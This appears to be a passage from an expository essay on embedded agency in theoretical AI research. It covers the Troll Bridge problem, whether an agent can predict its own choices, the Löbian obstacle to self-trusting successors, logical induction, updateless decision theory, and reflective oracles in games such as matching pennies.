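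Eisenstat's example originally had no troll. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one act pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and the other pays 5. Eisenstat offered it as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths could help separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones.

Refusing to cross is somewhat excusable for an agent that acts only on proof, because Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But an agent that weighs probabilities should be able to take the risk. If it thinks the bridge has a one in a thousand chance of blowing up, crossing should be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98.

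Demski shows that this agent still refuses to cross. It gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It follows a version of the chicken rule, crossing if its probability of crossing is 0, and otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the rule. Suppose the agent crosses even though its logic proves that crossing yields −10. It cannot have crossed for the expected value, which is −10 against 0 for the stream, so it must have crossed because of the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic therefore does prove that crossing yields −10, and the agent becomes certain of it. The agent would still refuse if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, giving up the 10 points for a safe crossing.

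Random exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count an exploratory crossing as a dumb one, and nearly the same proof still works. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points on each trip, before it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing.

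A simple learning machine that never reasons about proofs may do better. If the troll punishes only exploratory crossings, a machine that starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing keeps crossing. The troll could defeat this machine too, by also punishing any crossing not backed by a record of successful ones, but then no agent could ever build up such a record. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later essay by Demski, treats this failure as less serious, because the machine has no way to avoid it. The logical agent could apparently avoid its own failure by just crossing.

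### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

The first reader to comment on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent had better not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she shouldn't do it. This is a bad way to assess a move, because she is treating it as evidence that she is a poor player before working out what it leads to. The reader answered that a player who isn't sure of the checkmate may be right to take the warning seriously. Demski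 conceded this, but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the move looks stupid only because a player who made it would have to be stupid.

By the end of the exchange, Demski was willing to accept that the agent that needs proofs might be reasoning sensibly. The agent that weighs probabilities has no such defence, because its only reason to think crossing is foolish is the circular argument. This seems right, since the agent's certainty that the bridge will blow up does not come from any estimate of how likely its logic is to be inconsistent.

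Another reader argued that the agent's mistake is to reason about itself as an observer would. Someone watching the agent step onto the bridge would be right to conclude that its logic had failed and to expect an explosion, but the agent should not use that inference to decide whether to cross. Demski agrees and compares the case to the *smoking lesion*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that story, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The agent at the bridge likewise treats crossing as evidence that its own logic has failed.

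An agent using causal decision theory would hold the consistency of PA fixed, since crossing a bridge doesn't cause arithmetic to be inconsistent. If q is the probability that PA is consistent, crossing is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), which is positive when q is above one half. But the agent needs a rule for deciding which mathematical facts to hold fixed. Its own output is also a mathematical fact, and the agent can't hold that fixed while asking what would happen if it acted differently.

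Some readers defended the agent even here. One argued on its behalf that if its source code implies it won't take an action and it takes that action anyway, then PA is inconsistent, so in that sense its actions control whether PA is consistent. Demski does not find this claim absurd in itself, but points out that agents who think this way do badly. He regards the claim as the crux. Anyone who accepts that the agent controls the consistency of PA will think the problem is unfair and won't see the agent's refusal to cross as a mistake.

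Another proposal was that the agent should cross because it is usually reasonable, and then stop thinking about it. But an agent needs some time to think before its conclusions are worth much, and the argument against crossing is short enough that the agent may find it in that time. Demski prefers agents that learn from experience what follows from their acts, and that keep those expectations even when they conflict with a provable if-then statement. An agent that had often crossed similar bridges could then cross this one. A critic worried that an agent willing to ignore its own proofs would be unreliable elsewhere. Demski replies that something like this is unavoidable, because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will never cross.

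### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Philosophers argued about self-prediction long before anyone wrote these programs. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among several options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. On the strong thesis, you can't think you are 70 per cent likely to choose red wine while you are deciding between red and white. Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

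Spohn's first argument is that bets on your own acts do not reveal probabilities, although philosophers often use bets to measure them. In a bet on the weather, the highest ratio of price to prize you would accept reveals your probability. But whether you accept a bet on your own act depends only on how much you would gain. Suppose you prefer act B to act A, but would do A for a gain of more than 4. You would take a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, and then do A, because you would gain 5. You would refuse a bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6, because you would gain only 2, even though the price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases.

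Levi's argument, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), starts with an agent who prefers a to b. She can bet on a and then do a, so she should be willing to pay up to the full prize for the bet. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will do a. By the weak thesis, b is then no longer an option. Principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out, because the only options left would be the ones they permit. Levi concludes that, to avoid this, she should not assign probabilities to her options.

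Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Levi replies that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the act, so the agent can have no such doubt. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, instead rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. Hájek's objection is the better one, and Rabinowicz reaches a similar conclusion. Levi himself says that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates.

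Hájek also questions Levi's inference that an agent who is certain she will choose rationally is also certain which option she will choose. She may be sure that she will pick the best option and still need time to work out which it is. Even when she is certain that she will choose the red wine, she can choose the white.

Spohn's simpler argument is that an act's probability plays no part in choosing it. James Joyce accepts much of this. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he says it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". But he sees no need to ban probabilities for one's own acts, as long as they do not affect the expected utility of any act. Rabinowicz adds that they can be useful, for example in deciding which options deserve serious thought. Hájek describes some theories on which deliberation largely consists of revising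 these probabilities.

Hájek also complains that gaps in an agent's probabilities would spread. If a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq cannot have a probability for going to Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes there, then he cannot have a probability for her worrying either. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. While Miss Marple paces the garden thinking over new evidence, it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent sure the butler did it, although she was before lunch. Liu and Price defend a narrower version of the strong thesis, in which an agent deciding what to do cannot at the same time treat her choice as something to predict from evidence. For her, the question "What will I do?" becomes "What should I do?" They argue that Joyce and Levi largely agree once each side's terms are clear.

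The formal results support the weak thesis. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 cannot use conditional probability to value taking it. The chicken rule comes close to implementing the weak thesis, since it prevents a consistent agent from proving that it won't take a given option.

These examples do not support the strong thesis. The agent that searches for proofs takes the $5 even though it assigns no probabilities to its acts or to anything else. Its mistake is close to the one Joyce describes, because it uses a fact about which bill it will take to estimate what the other bill is worth. In the cosmic-ray example, an agent whose probabilities are all well defined makes the same mistake.

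Joyce's condition is easier to state than to program, because the agent would need to work out, from its own code and the world's, what each act would lead to, whether or not it will take that act. Hájek would treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, which would avoid the 0/0. The $10 could then have a value, but this alone does not determine what it should be. At the troll's bridge, any conditional probabilities that are consistent with the agent's proofs will still give crossing a value of −10.

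## Trusting a later version of oneself

AIXI plans as though it will always choose well later. An embedded agent can't assume this, because it is a physical object that accidents, other people or its own decisions may alter, so it has to predict what it will do later. Demski and Garrabrant therefore see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same.

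An agent usually can't predict in detail what its later self will do. Someone visiting a new city plans her driving route in advance but not every step she will take, and leaves the rest to her later self. If the later self is smarter, detailed prediction is impossible in principle, because an agent that could work out everything a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the *Vingean principle*. The agent has to judge its successor by general facts about how the successor reasons. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't account for such judgements, because an ideal Bayesian that knows its successor's code also knows everything the successor will do.

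### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that take only actions they can prove safe. They asked whether such an agent could approve a successor that reasons as it does, which could approve another, and so on. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, a problem they named the *Löbian obstacle*.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version. The agent has a safe default act, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted program suggests another act, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested act. Otherwise, it takes the default. The proofs use a theory T, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.

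Suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a new version that has a better suggester but the same checker and the same theory. To approve it, the agent needs an argument like this:

1. The new version will take either its default act or an act for which it has checked a proof.
2. If it takes the default, it does exactly as well as the default.
3. If it takes another act, a, then T proves "a is at least as good as the default".
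4. Whatever T proves is true, so a is at least as good as the default.
5. Either way, the new version does at least as well as its default.

The agent's designers can argue like this because they believe that T proves only truths. But the agent has to carry out the whole argument in T, so for step 4 it needs T to prove □P → P for every act a that the new version might take, where P is "a is at least as good as the default". By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P only if it proves P. T would then have to prove that every possible act is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst act.

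Adding step 4 to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent. If P is "0 = 1", the axiom amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and T, like PA, can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The agent would not need step 4 if it knew which act and which proof the new version would come up with, since it could then check that proof itself. But by the Vingean principle, it cannot know this in advance about a smarter successor.

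The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can carry out step 4 for a successor that uses T₆. After seven replacements, the successor uses T₀ and cannot justify another replacement in this way. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone this, and each new version would prove less than the one before.

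The obstacle also affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such a machine cannot prove that another Gödel machine with the same theory is safe. Fallenstein and Soares add that it cannot prove a rewrite is strictly better than its default of remaining a Gödel machine, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a machine using one might accept any suggestion, including, by luck, the best possible one.

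Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief. In the usual logic of belief, a rational person never believes a contradiction, and she believes that she has the beliefs she has. If she can also consider sentences about her own belief in them, such as "if I believe this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2", Löb's theorem holds for belief as it does for proof. She accepts that she believes no contradiction, so she accepts "if I believe a contradiction, it is true". Löb's theorem then implies that she believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker sets of axioms that avoid this. Real people can avoid it even without weaker axioms, because the derivation assumes that she believes every theorem of the logic, and nobody does.

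### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too easily. Suppose it wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed even if I wait again.
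3. Whatever I prove is true, so the button will get pressed in either case.
4. It is therefore fine not to press it now.

The agent waits, reasons the same way at every later step, and never presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids it because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't justify step 3, so it can't approve waiting, and it falls back on its default act of pressing the button.

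A reader of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the argument has no starting point, because each agent relies on the next to press the button and none ever has to. If the chain of successors must end, because the universe is finite or the first agent built in a countdown, one of the agents will press it. An impatient agent also has a reason to act. If each step of delay reduces the value by 1 per cent, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99.

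These are good replies to the story about the button, but the story is also a test of ways of reasoning. An agent that proves the button will get pressed, when it never will, has proved something false, and it may also prove false things about other subjects.

### Partial repairs

Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, each of which proves that the next is right about certain sentences. These sentences say that something holds at every time, and a finite calculation can check each time separately. "The machine never destroys the world" can have this form if the world is computable. "The button will eventually get pressed" does not, because it says that something happens at some time, so the agent can't use the sequence to justify waiting forever. Because the sequence is infinite, the agent can approve any number of successors.

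Comparisons of value can also take this form if later steps count for less. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all later steps together can add at most 1/1024. "Act a is at least as good as the default" then means that, at every time, the utility from a so far plus the most it could still add is at least the utility from the default so far. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends an earlier result of this kind to worlds described by certain causal diagrams.

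Demski and Garrabrant note that the results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best. Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents will not reason about the physical world by proof alone. They defend the approach because formal logic suits reasoning about source code, and because similar problems can appear without formal logic. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

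Programmers can avoid the obstacle by trusting one part of the system without asking the system to prove that part sound. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a program that can change its own interpreter, the part that determines what its commands mean, if it supplies a proof that a small checker accepts. In one test, the new rule treated a number at the start of a list as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepted this rule because existing commands such as (+ 1 2) kept their results, but it rejected a rule that would double every numerical result. The program can also change the standard for accepting changes, but only with approval from one level up, much as T₇ can justify trust in T₆.

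Many self-modifying programs don't use proofs. Coding agents that edit their own code, for example, often choose successors by their scores on programming tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores are a poor guide to how well a successor will improve itself. A high score may be a reason to trust a successor with the current task, but it is a weaker reason to trust it to choose the next successor.

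### Logical induction

One participant in the discussion of *seeking collaborators* had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seemed strong enough. An agent that reasons with probabilities needs to assign them to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted, including claims about what its own code will do. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a way to do this, called *logical induction*.

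Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains logical induction as a stock market. Each sentence φ is a share that can be thought of as paying $1 if φ is true, and its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), serves as the probability of φ. A slow process proves more and more theorems over time. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that calculates in polynomial time (roughly, a reasonable amount of time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

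Logical induction weakens a traditional test of rationality, which is that nobody should be able to offer you a set of bets certain to lose you money. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of your beliefs can beat you just because you haven't worked them all out. Logical induction requires only protection against traders with limited computing power. Suppose a market trades shares that pay $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. If it prices them at 20 cents for digit after digit, and a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who keeps selling will earn about 10 cents a share, with no limit on the total. At 10 cents, a trader who can't compute the digits or find a pattern in them can't profit this way.

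The same reasoning gives a logical inductor a kind of trust in its later beliefs. Suppose the price of φ is 0.5 today, although the market is confident, with good reason, that it will be 0.8 next week. A trader can buy at 0.5 and sell at 0.8. If such opportunities kept coming up, the profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering them. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that, in the long run, today's price approximately matches the price that the inductor now expects for a later day. They also proved a conditional version, which says roughly that for a later day m,

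Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

The inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p. (The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly because some sentences refer to their own probabilities.) This trust respects the Vingean principle because it does not require the inductor to predict its later probability. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle because it is approximate and stops short of proof.

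The guarantee applies only in the long run, so the early prices can be almost anything. It also covers only beliefs, so an agent can be sure that its later self will have accurate beliefs and still want to stop that self from acting on them.

### The High/Low card game

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding after examining it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate reflective inconsistency with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best to state his honest probability. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

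Alice has four policies, and Bob's skill means that he draws the right conclusion from her silence under each of them.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only low cards | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only high cards | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show the card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

Only the first policy keeps Bob at p = 1/2. The others all tell him which card she has, even when she says nothing.

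Now suppose that Alice decides card by card, and that her card is low. Showing it costs her nothing, while staying silent loses her money if Bob gives any probability to a high card. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should show it. But Bob knows she reasons this way, so he takes silence as proof of a high card, and her average loss is 50 cents. Her way of deciding is not reflectively consistent, because before the deal she would pay up to 25 cents to become someone who never shows her card, provided Bob knew about the change.

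Demski and Garrabrant note that the game is equivalent to *counterfactual mugging*, a problem in which a perfect predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. Similarly, a policy of staying silent with a low card costs Alice 25 cents when the card is low and saves her 75 cents when it is high.

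Defenders of causal decision theory can answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that it may be rational for Alice to bind herself before the deal, but if she hasn't, she should still show a low card. Demski and colleagues themselves call reflective consistency a rather strict condition. It matters more for agents that can rewrite themselves. If Alice could do so and foresaw the game, she would change how she decides before it began, and would no longer be deciding card by card.

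### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. It tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent's response to an observation o is

arg max(a) E(U | the agent responds to o with a)

where the expected utility E uses the probabilities that the agent had before observing anything. When Alice sees a low card, she still gives equal weight to both cards. If she expects to stay silent with a high card, then showing low cards has an average loss of 50 cents and hiding them has an average loss of 25. She keeps quiet and needs no commitment.

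UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to choosing green in the other round, pressing green is worth 10q dollars on average and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below 1/3, and can end up with $5 instead of $10. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the responses to all observations together, so it compares all four combinations of buttons and picks green both times.

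Demski and colleagues ask when such agents would leave themselves unchanged. They say that an agent trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that agent. They have to assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it decides. The troll under the bridge is not fair, because it punishes crossing "for a dumb reason".

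A short proof shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself in a fair world. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If the first policy involves altering a circuit with a soldering iron, the second only pretends to alter it. The two policies are worth the same in such a world, and UDT 1.1 has already considered both. But this agent has little need to trust a later version of itself, because it chooses all its later responses in one enormous calculation at the start.

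UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so a later choice can surprise the agent. Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that a UDT 1.0 agent also has no reason to rewrite itself, even if it knows only that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule. They assume that the agent has no coordination problems like the one with the buttons, and that each rewrite changes its response to only one observation. They also assume that the agent rates its later choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best one. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that this assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

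### What an earlier self cannot foresee

Demski and Garrabrant object that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Alice has two possible observations and four policies to consider. After 20 yes-or-no observations, an agent could be in any of 2²⁰ situations, or about a million. With two possible acts in each, it has about 2^(1,000,000) policies to compare. Under UDT, the earlier self has to make this comparison, though it has usually learned less than the later self and may also be less intelligent. An agent that learns will also think of possibilities its earlier self never considered, and the earlier self cannot sensibly commit to a response to those.

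The earlier self's probabilities may also be poor. It would be foolish for a logical inductor to follow its first prices forever just because an earlier self set them. Demski and colleagues look for a solution in a version of counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those demonstration tosses, you should use them to estimate the probability h of heads, and pay if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, which means h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the demonstration and pay. UDT therefore already learns from evidence in the usual way when its payoff doesn't depend on what it would have done with different evidence.

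They hope that an agent could treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, relying on its later and better conclusions unless it has a particular reason not to. But it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking for longer. One option is to count all of the agent's current beliefs as the observation. In logical induction, however, a sentence that lists all the current prices is far longer than any sentence that has a price yet, so the agent has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified form of logical induction that extends probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this form would support a version of UDT 1.0 that trusts itself, given some further rules to keep these probabilities coherent, but they have not proved this.

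## Matching pennies between players who model each other

In the High/Low card game, Bob has to predict Alice, but Alice only needs to know that he is good at it. In *matching pennies*, the players have to predict each other. Mia and Dan each choose heads or tails at the same moment. Mia wins a dollar if the coins match, and Dan wins a dollar if they differ.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. Mia's obvious plan is to run Dan's program and copy its output, while Dan's is to run Mia's program and output the opposite. But running Dan's program involves simulating Mia's, which involves simulating Dan's, and so on without end, so neither program ever makes a choice.

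A cleverer method than simulation would not help. If m and d are Mia's and Dan's choices and both players predict correctly, then m = d and d = not-m. This gives m = not-m, the same contradiction as with the machine that defies predictions, although neither player here is trying to defy one. The game theorist Ken Binmore concluded that a machine may be able to predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing the game. Even a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, is not enough. Mia could use one to predict an ordinary program, but she could not, in general, predict Dan if he had one too.

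### What an equilibrium leaves out

Game theorists usually avoid the contradiction by letting players randomise. If Dan plays heads with probability q, Mia wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. At q = 1/2, both choices give her the same chance of winning, so she can do no better than toss a fair coin herself. Likewise, if Mia tosses a fair coin, Dan can do no better than toss one too. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. The only equilibrium of this game is for both players to toss fair coins.

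The contradiction disappears because each player now predicts only the other's odds. But the definition gives no reason for Mia to believe that q is 1/2. If she does believe it, she has no reason to toss a coin rather than always play heads, since both would do equally well.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a rock, paper, scissors player whose opponent has mostly chosen rock. It would be natural to choose paper, but the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. An embedded agent has to form beliefs about other players from a prior and evidence, as it does about everything else. Fallenstein and colleagues similarly object that game theory starts from a list of the players, as if they were fundamentally different from rocks or clouds.

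### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game forever and see each other's moves can learn to play an equilibrium. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives a move, or the odds of each move, after every possible history. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, updates them by Bayes' law, and plays a best response. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", which means that every player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Under this condition, they all learn to predict the course of play, which comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

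This condition is hard to meet because the other players are choosing best responses to their own beliefs. The strategies that Mia considers possible for Dan must therefore include best responses to beliefs about strategies of the same kind. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate. One such set contains the strategy "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever" for each t, plus a version that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best response. *A Formal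 Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is enough to remove this property, because the best response is then a more complicated strategy outside the set. AIXI is an extreme case, since it considers every program but is not a program itself.

### Why longer lists do not help

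Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows the difficulty with three strategies for matching pennies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin in every round. Suppose Mia and Dan each think the other is equally likely to be using any of the three. If Dan's first move is heads, Mia's probability for "always heads" rises to 2/3 and her probability for the coin stays at 1/3, so she expects heads next with probability 5/6. From the second round on, one best plan for Mia is to keep copying Dan's first move, and one best plan for Dan is to keep playing the opposite of Mia's first move. Neither plan is one of the three strategies.

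| First round (Mia, Dan) | Every later round | Winner of every later round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Dan |
| Heads, tails | Tails, tails | Mia |
| Tails, heads | Heads, heads | Mia |
| Tails, tails | Tails, heads | Dan |

Whoever loses the first round wins all the others. In the top row, Dan's first move shows Mia that he is not playing "always tails", and his second shows that he is not playing "always heads". She concludes that he is tossing a fair coin, and she still believes this after he has played tails a thousand times in a row. Against a fair coin, heads and tails are equally good, so she has no reason to stop playing heads.

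Nachbar proves that longer lists have the same problem if they are *neutral*. Roughly, a neutral list does not depend on the payoffs, treats players and moves alike, and includes simple variants of each strategy, such as one that swaps heads and tails. For every strategy that randomises, it also includes a deterministic one that makes only moves the random one might have made. For matching pennies, the argument runs as follows:

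1. Suppose that a deterministic strategy s on the list is a best response to Mia's beliefs.
2. Because the list is neutral, Dan's list includes a strategy s′ that beats s in every round.
3. If Mia could learn to predict s′, she would expect to go on losing with s and would switch, so s would not be a best response.
4. She must therefore be so sure that Dan is not using s′ that she could never learn to predict it.

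So no beliefs allow the players both to learn to predict every strategy on the list and to find a best response on it. Adding random strategies to the list doesn't help, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is each deterministic strategy it might turn out to follow.

Nachbar claims only that learning can fail. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy on the list. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, where both players gain by making compatible choices.

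Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn. In their version of the game, Dan buys Mia an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, Mia buys Dan a coke or a bag of chips, depending on whose coin shows heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

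Suppose that after ten rounds Dan thinks Mia will play heads with probability 0.127. A rational player takes the better option even if it is only slightly better, so Dan will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him at that probability. There are finitely many histories of ten rounds, so he could have reached only finitely many predictions. If his preferences could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that one of those predictions gives an exact tie is zero. The same holds for Mia and for every other round, so with probability 1 neither player ever randomises. But they cannot both predict well if neither randomises.

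Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Heads and tails might still come up about as often as in an equilibrium, because overall frequencies can stabilize even when the players predict the next round badly.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues get around the contradiction with an imaginary device, a *reflective oracle*. A query to the oracle O consists of a machine M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The machine may toss coins, and it may query O as well. If M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, then:

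- O(M, p) = 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p.
- O(M, p) = 0 if M outputs 1 with probability less than p.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may return either answer, and may choose at random with any odds.

Now take a machine that queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

M outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2)

Let q be the probability that M outputs 1. If q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would return 1, so M would always output 0 and q would be 0. If q were less than 1/2, the oracle would return 0, so M would always output 1 and q would be 1. Both are contradictions, so q = 1/2. Since M outputs 1 exactly when the oracle returns 0, the oracle must return 0 and 1 with equal probability.

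The oracle can't always toss a fair coin when there is a tie. If M used 0.7 in place of 1/2, the same argument would give q = 0.7, and the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.3.

Mia and Dan can now play matching pennies by querying the oracle. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let u be Mia's expected winnings from each move. She describes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

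(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1) / 2

and plays O(E, 1/2). This is greater than 1/2 exactly when heads is the better move. If Dan plays heads with probability q, then u(heads) = q and u(tails) = 1 − q, so the formula gives q. Mia therefore plays heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. Dan has a similar machine and does the opposite with r, the probability that Mia plays heads.

If r were above 1/2, Dan would always play tails, so Mia would too, and r would be 0. If r were below 1/2, both would always play heads, and r would be 1. So r must be 1/2. q must also be 1/2, because otherwise Mia would always make the same move, and r would be 0 or 1. The reasoning doesn't loop forever because Mia never runs Dan's program. She makes a single query about a machine that refers to his program, and any randomness in her choice comes from the oracle.

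Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers choosing which side of the road to use will both keep left with some oracles and both keep right with others. So the oracle still determines what the players believe about each other, as the choice of an equilibrium did. This is still an advance, because each player now treats the other as an ordinary part of the world and nobody has to supply a list of players.

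### Why such oracles exist

A table can describe an oracle by giving, for every possible query, the probability that the oracle returns 1. Running all the machines with answers drawn from this table determines which entries the definition allows. The oracle is reflective if every entry in the table is allowed, which makes the table a fixed point.

Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1. The machine that does the opposite then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, the definition requires x = 1, and if x is above 1/2, it requires x = 0. At x = 1/2 it allows any value from 0 to 1, so x = 1/2 is a fixed point. If the oracle could not randomise at equality, the allowed answer would jump from 1 to 0 and there would be no fixed point.

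In MacKay's breathing example, a correct forecast had to exist because the response was continuous. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani extends this kind of result to rules that allow a range of answers at some points. Wyeth and colleagues apply Ky Fan's version, which works for a table with infinitely many entries.

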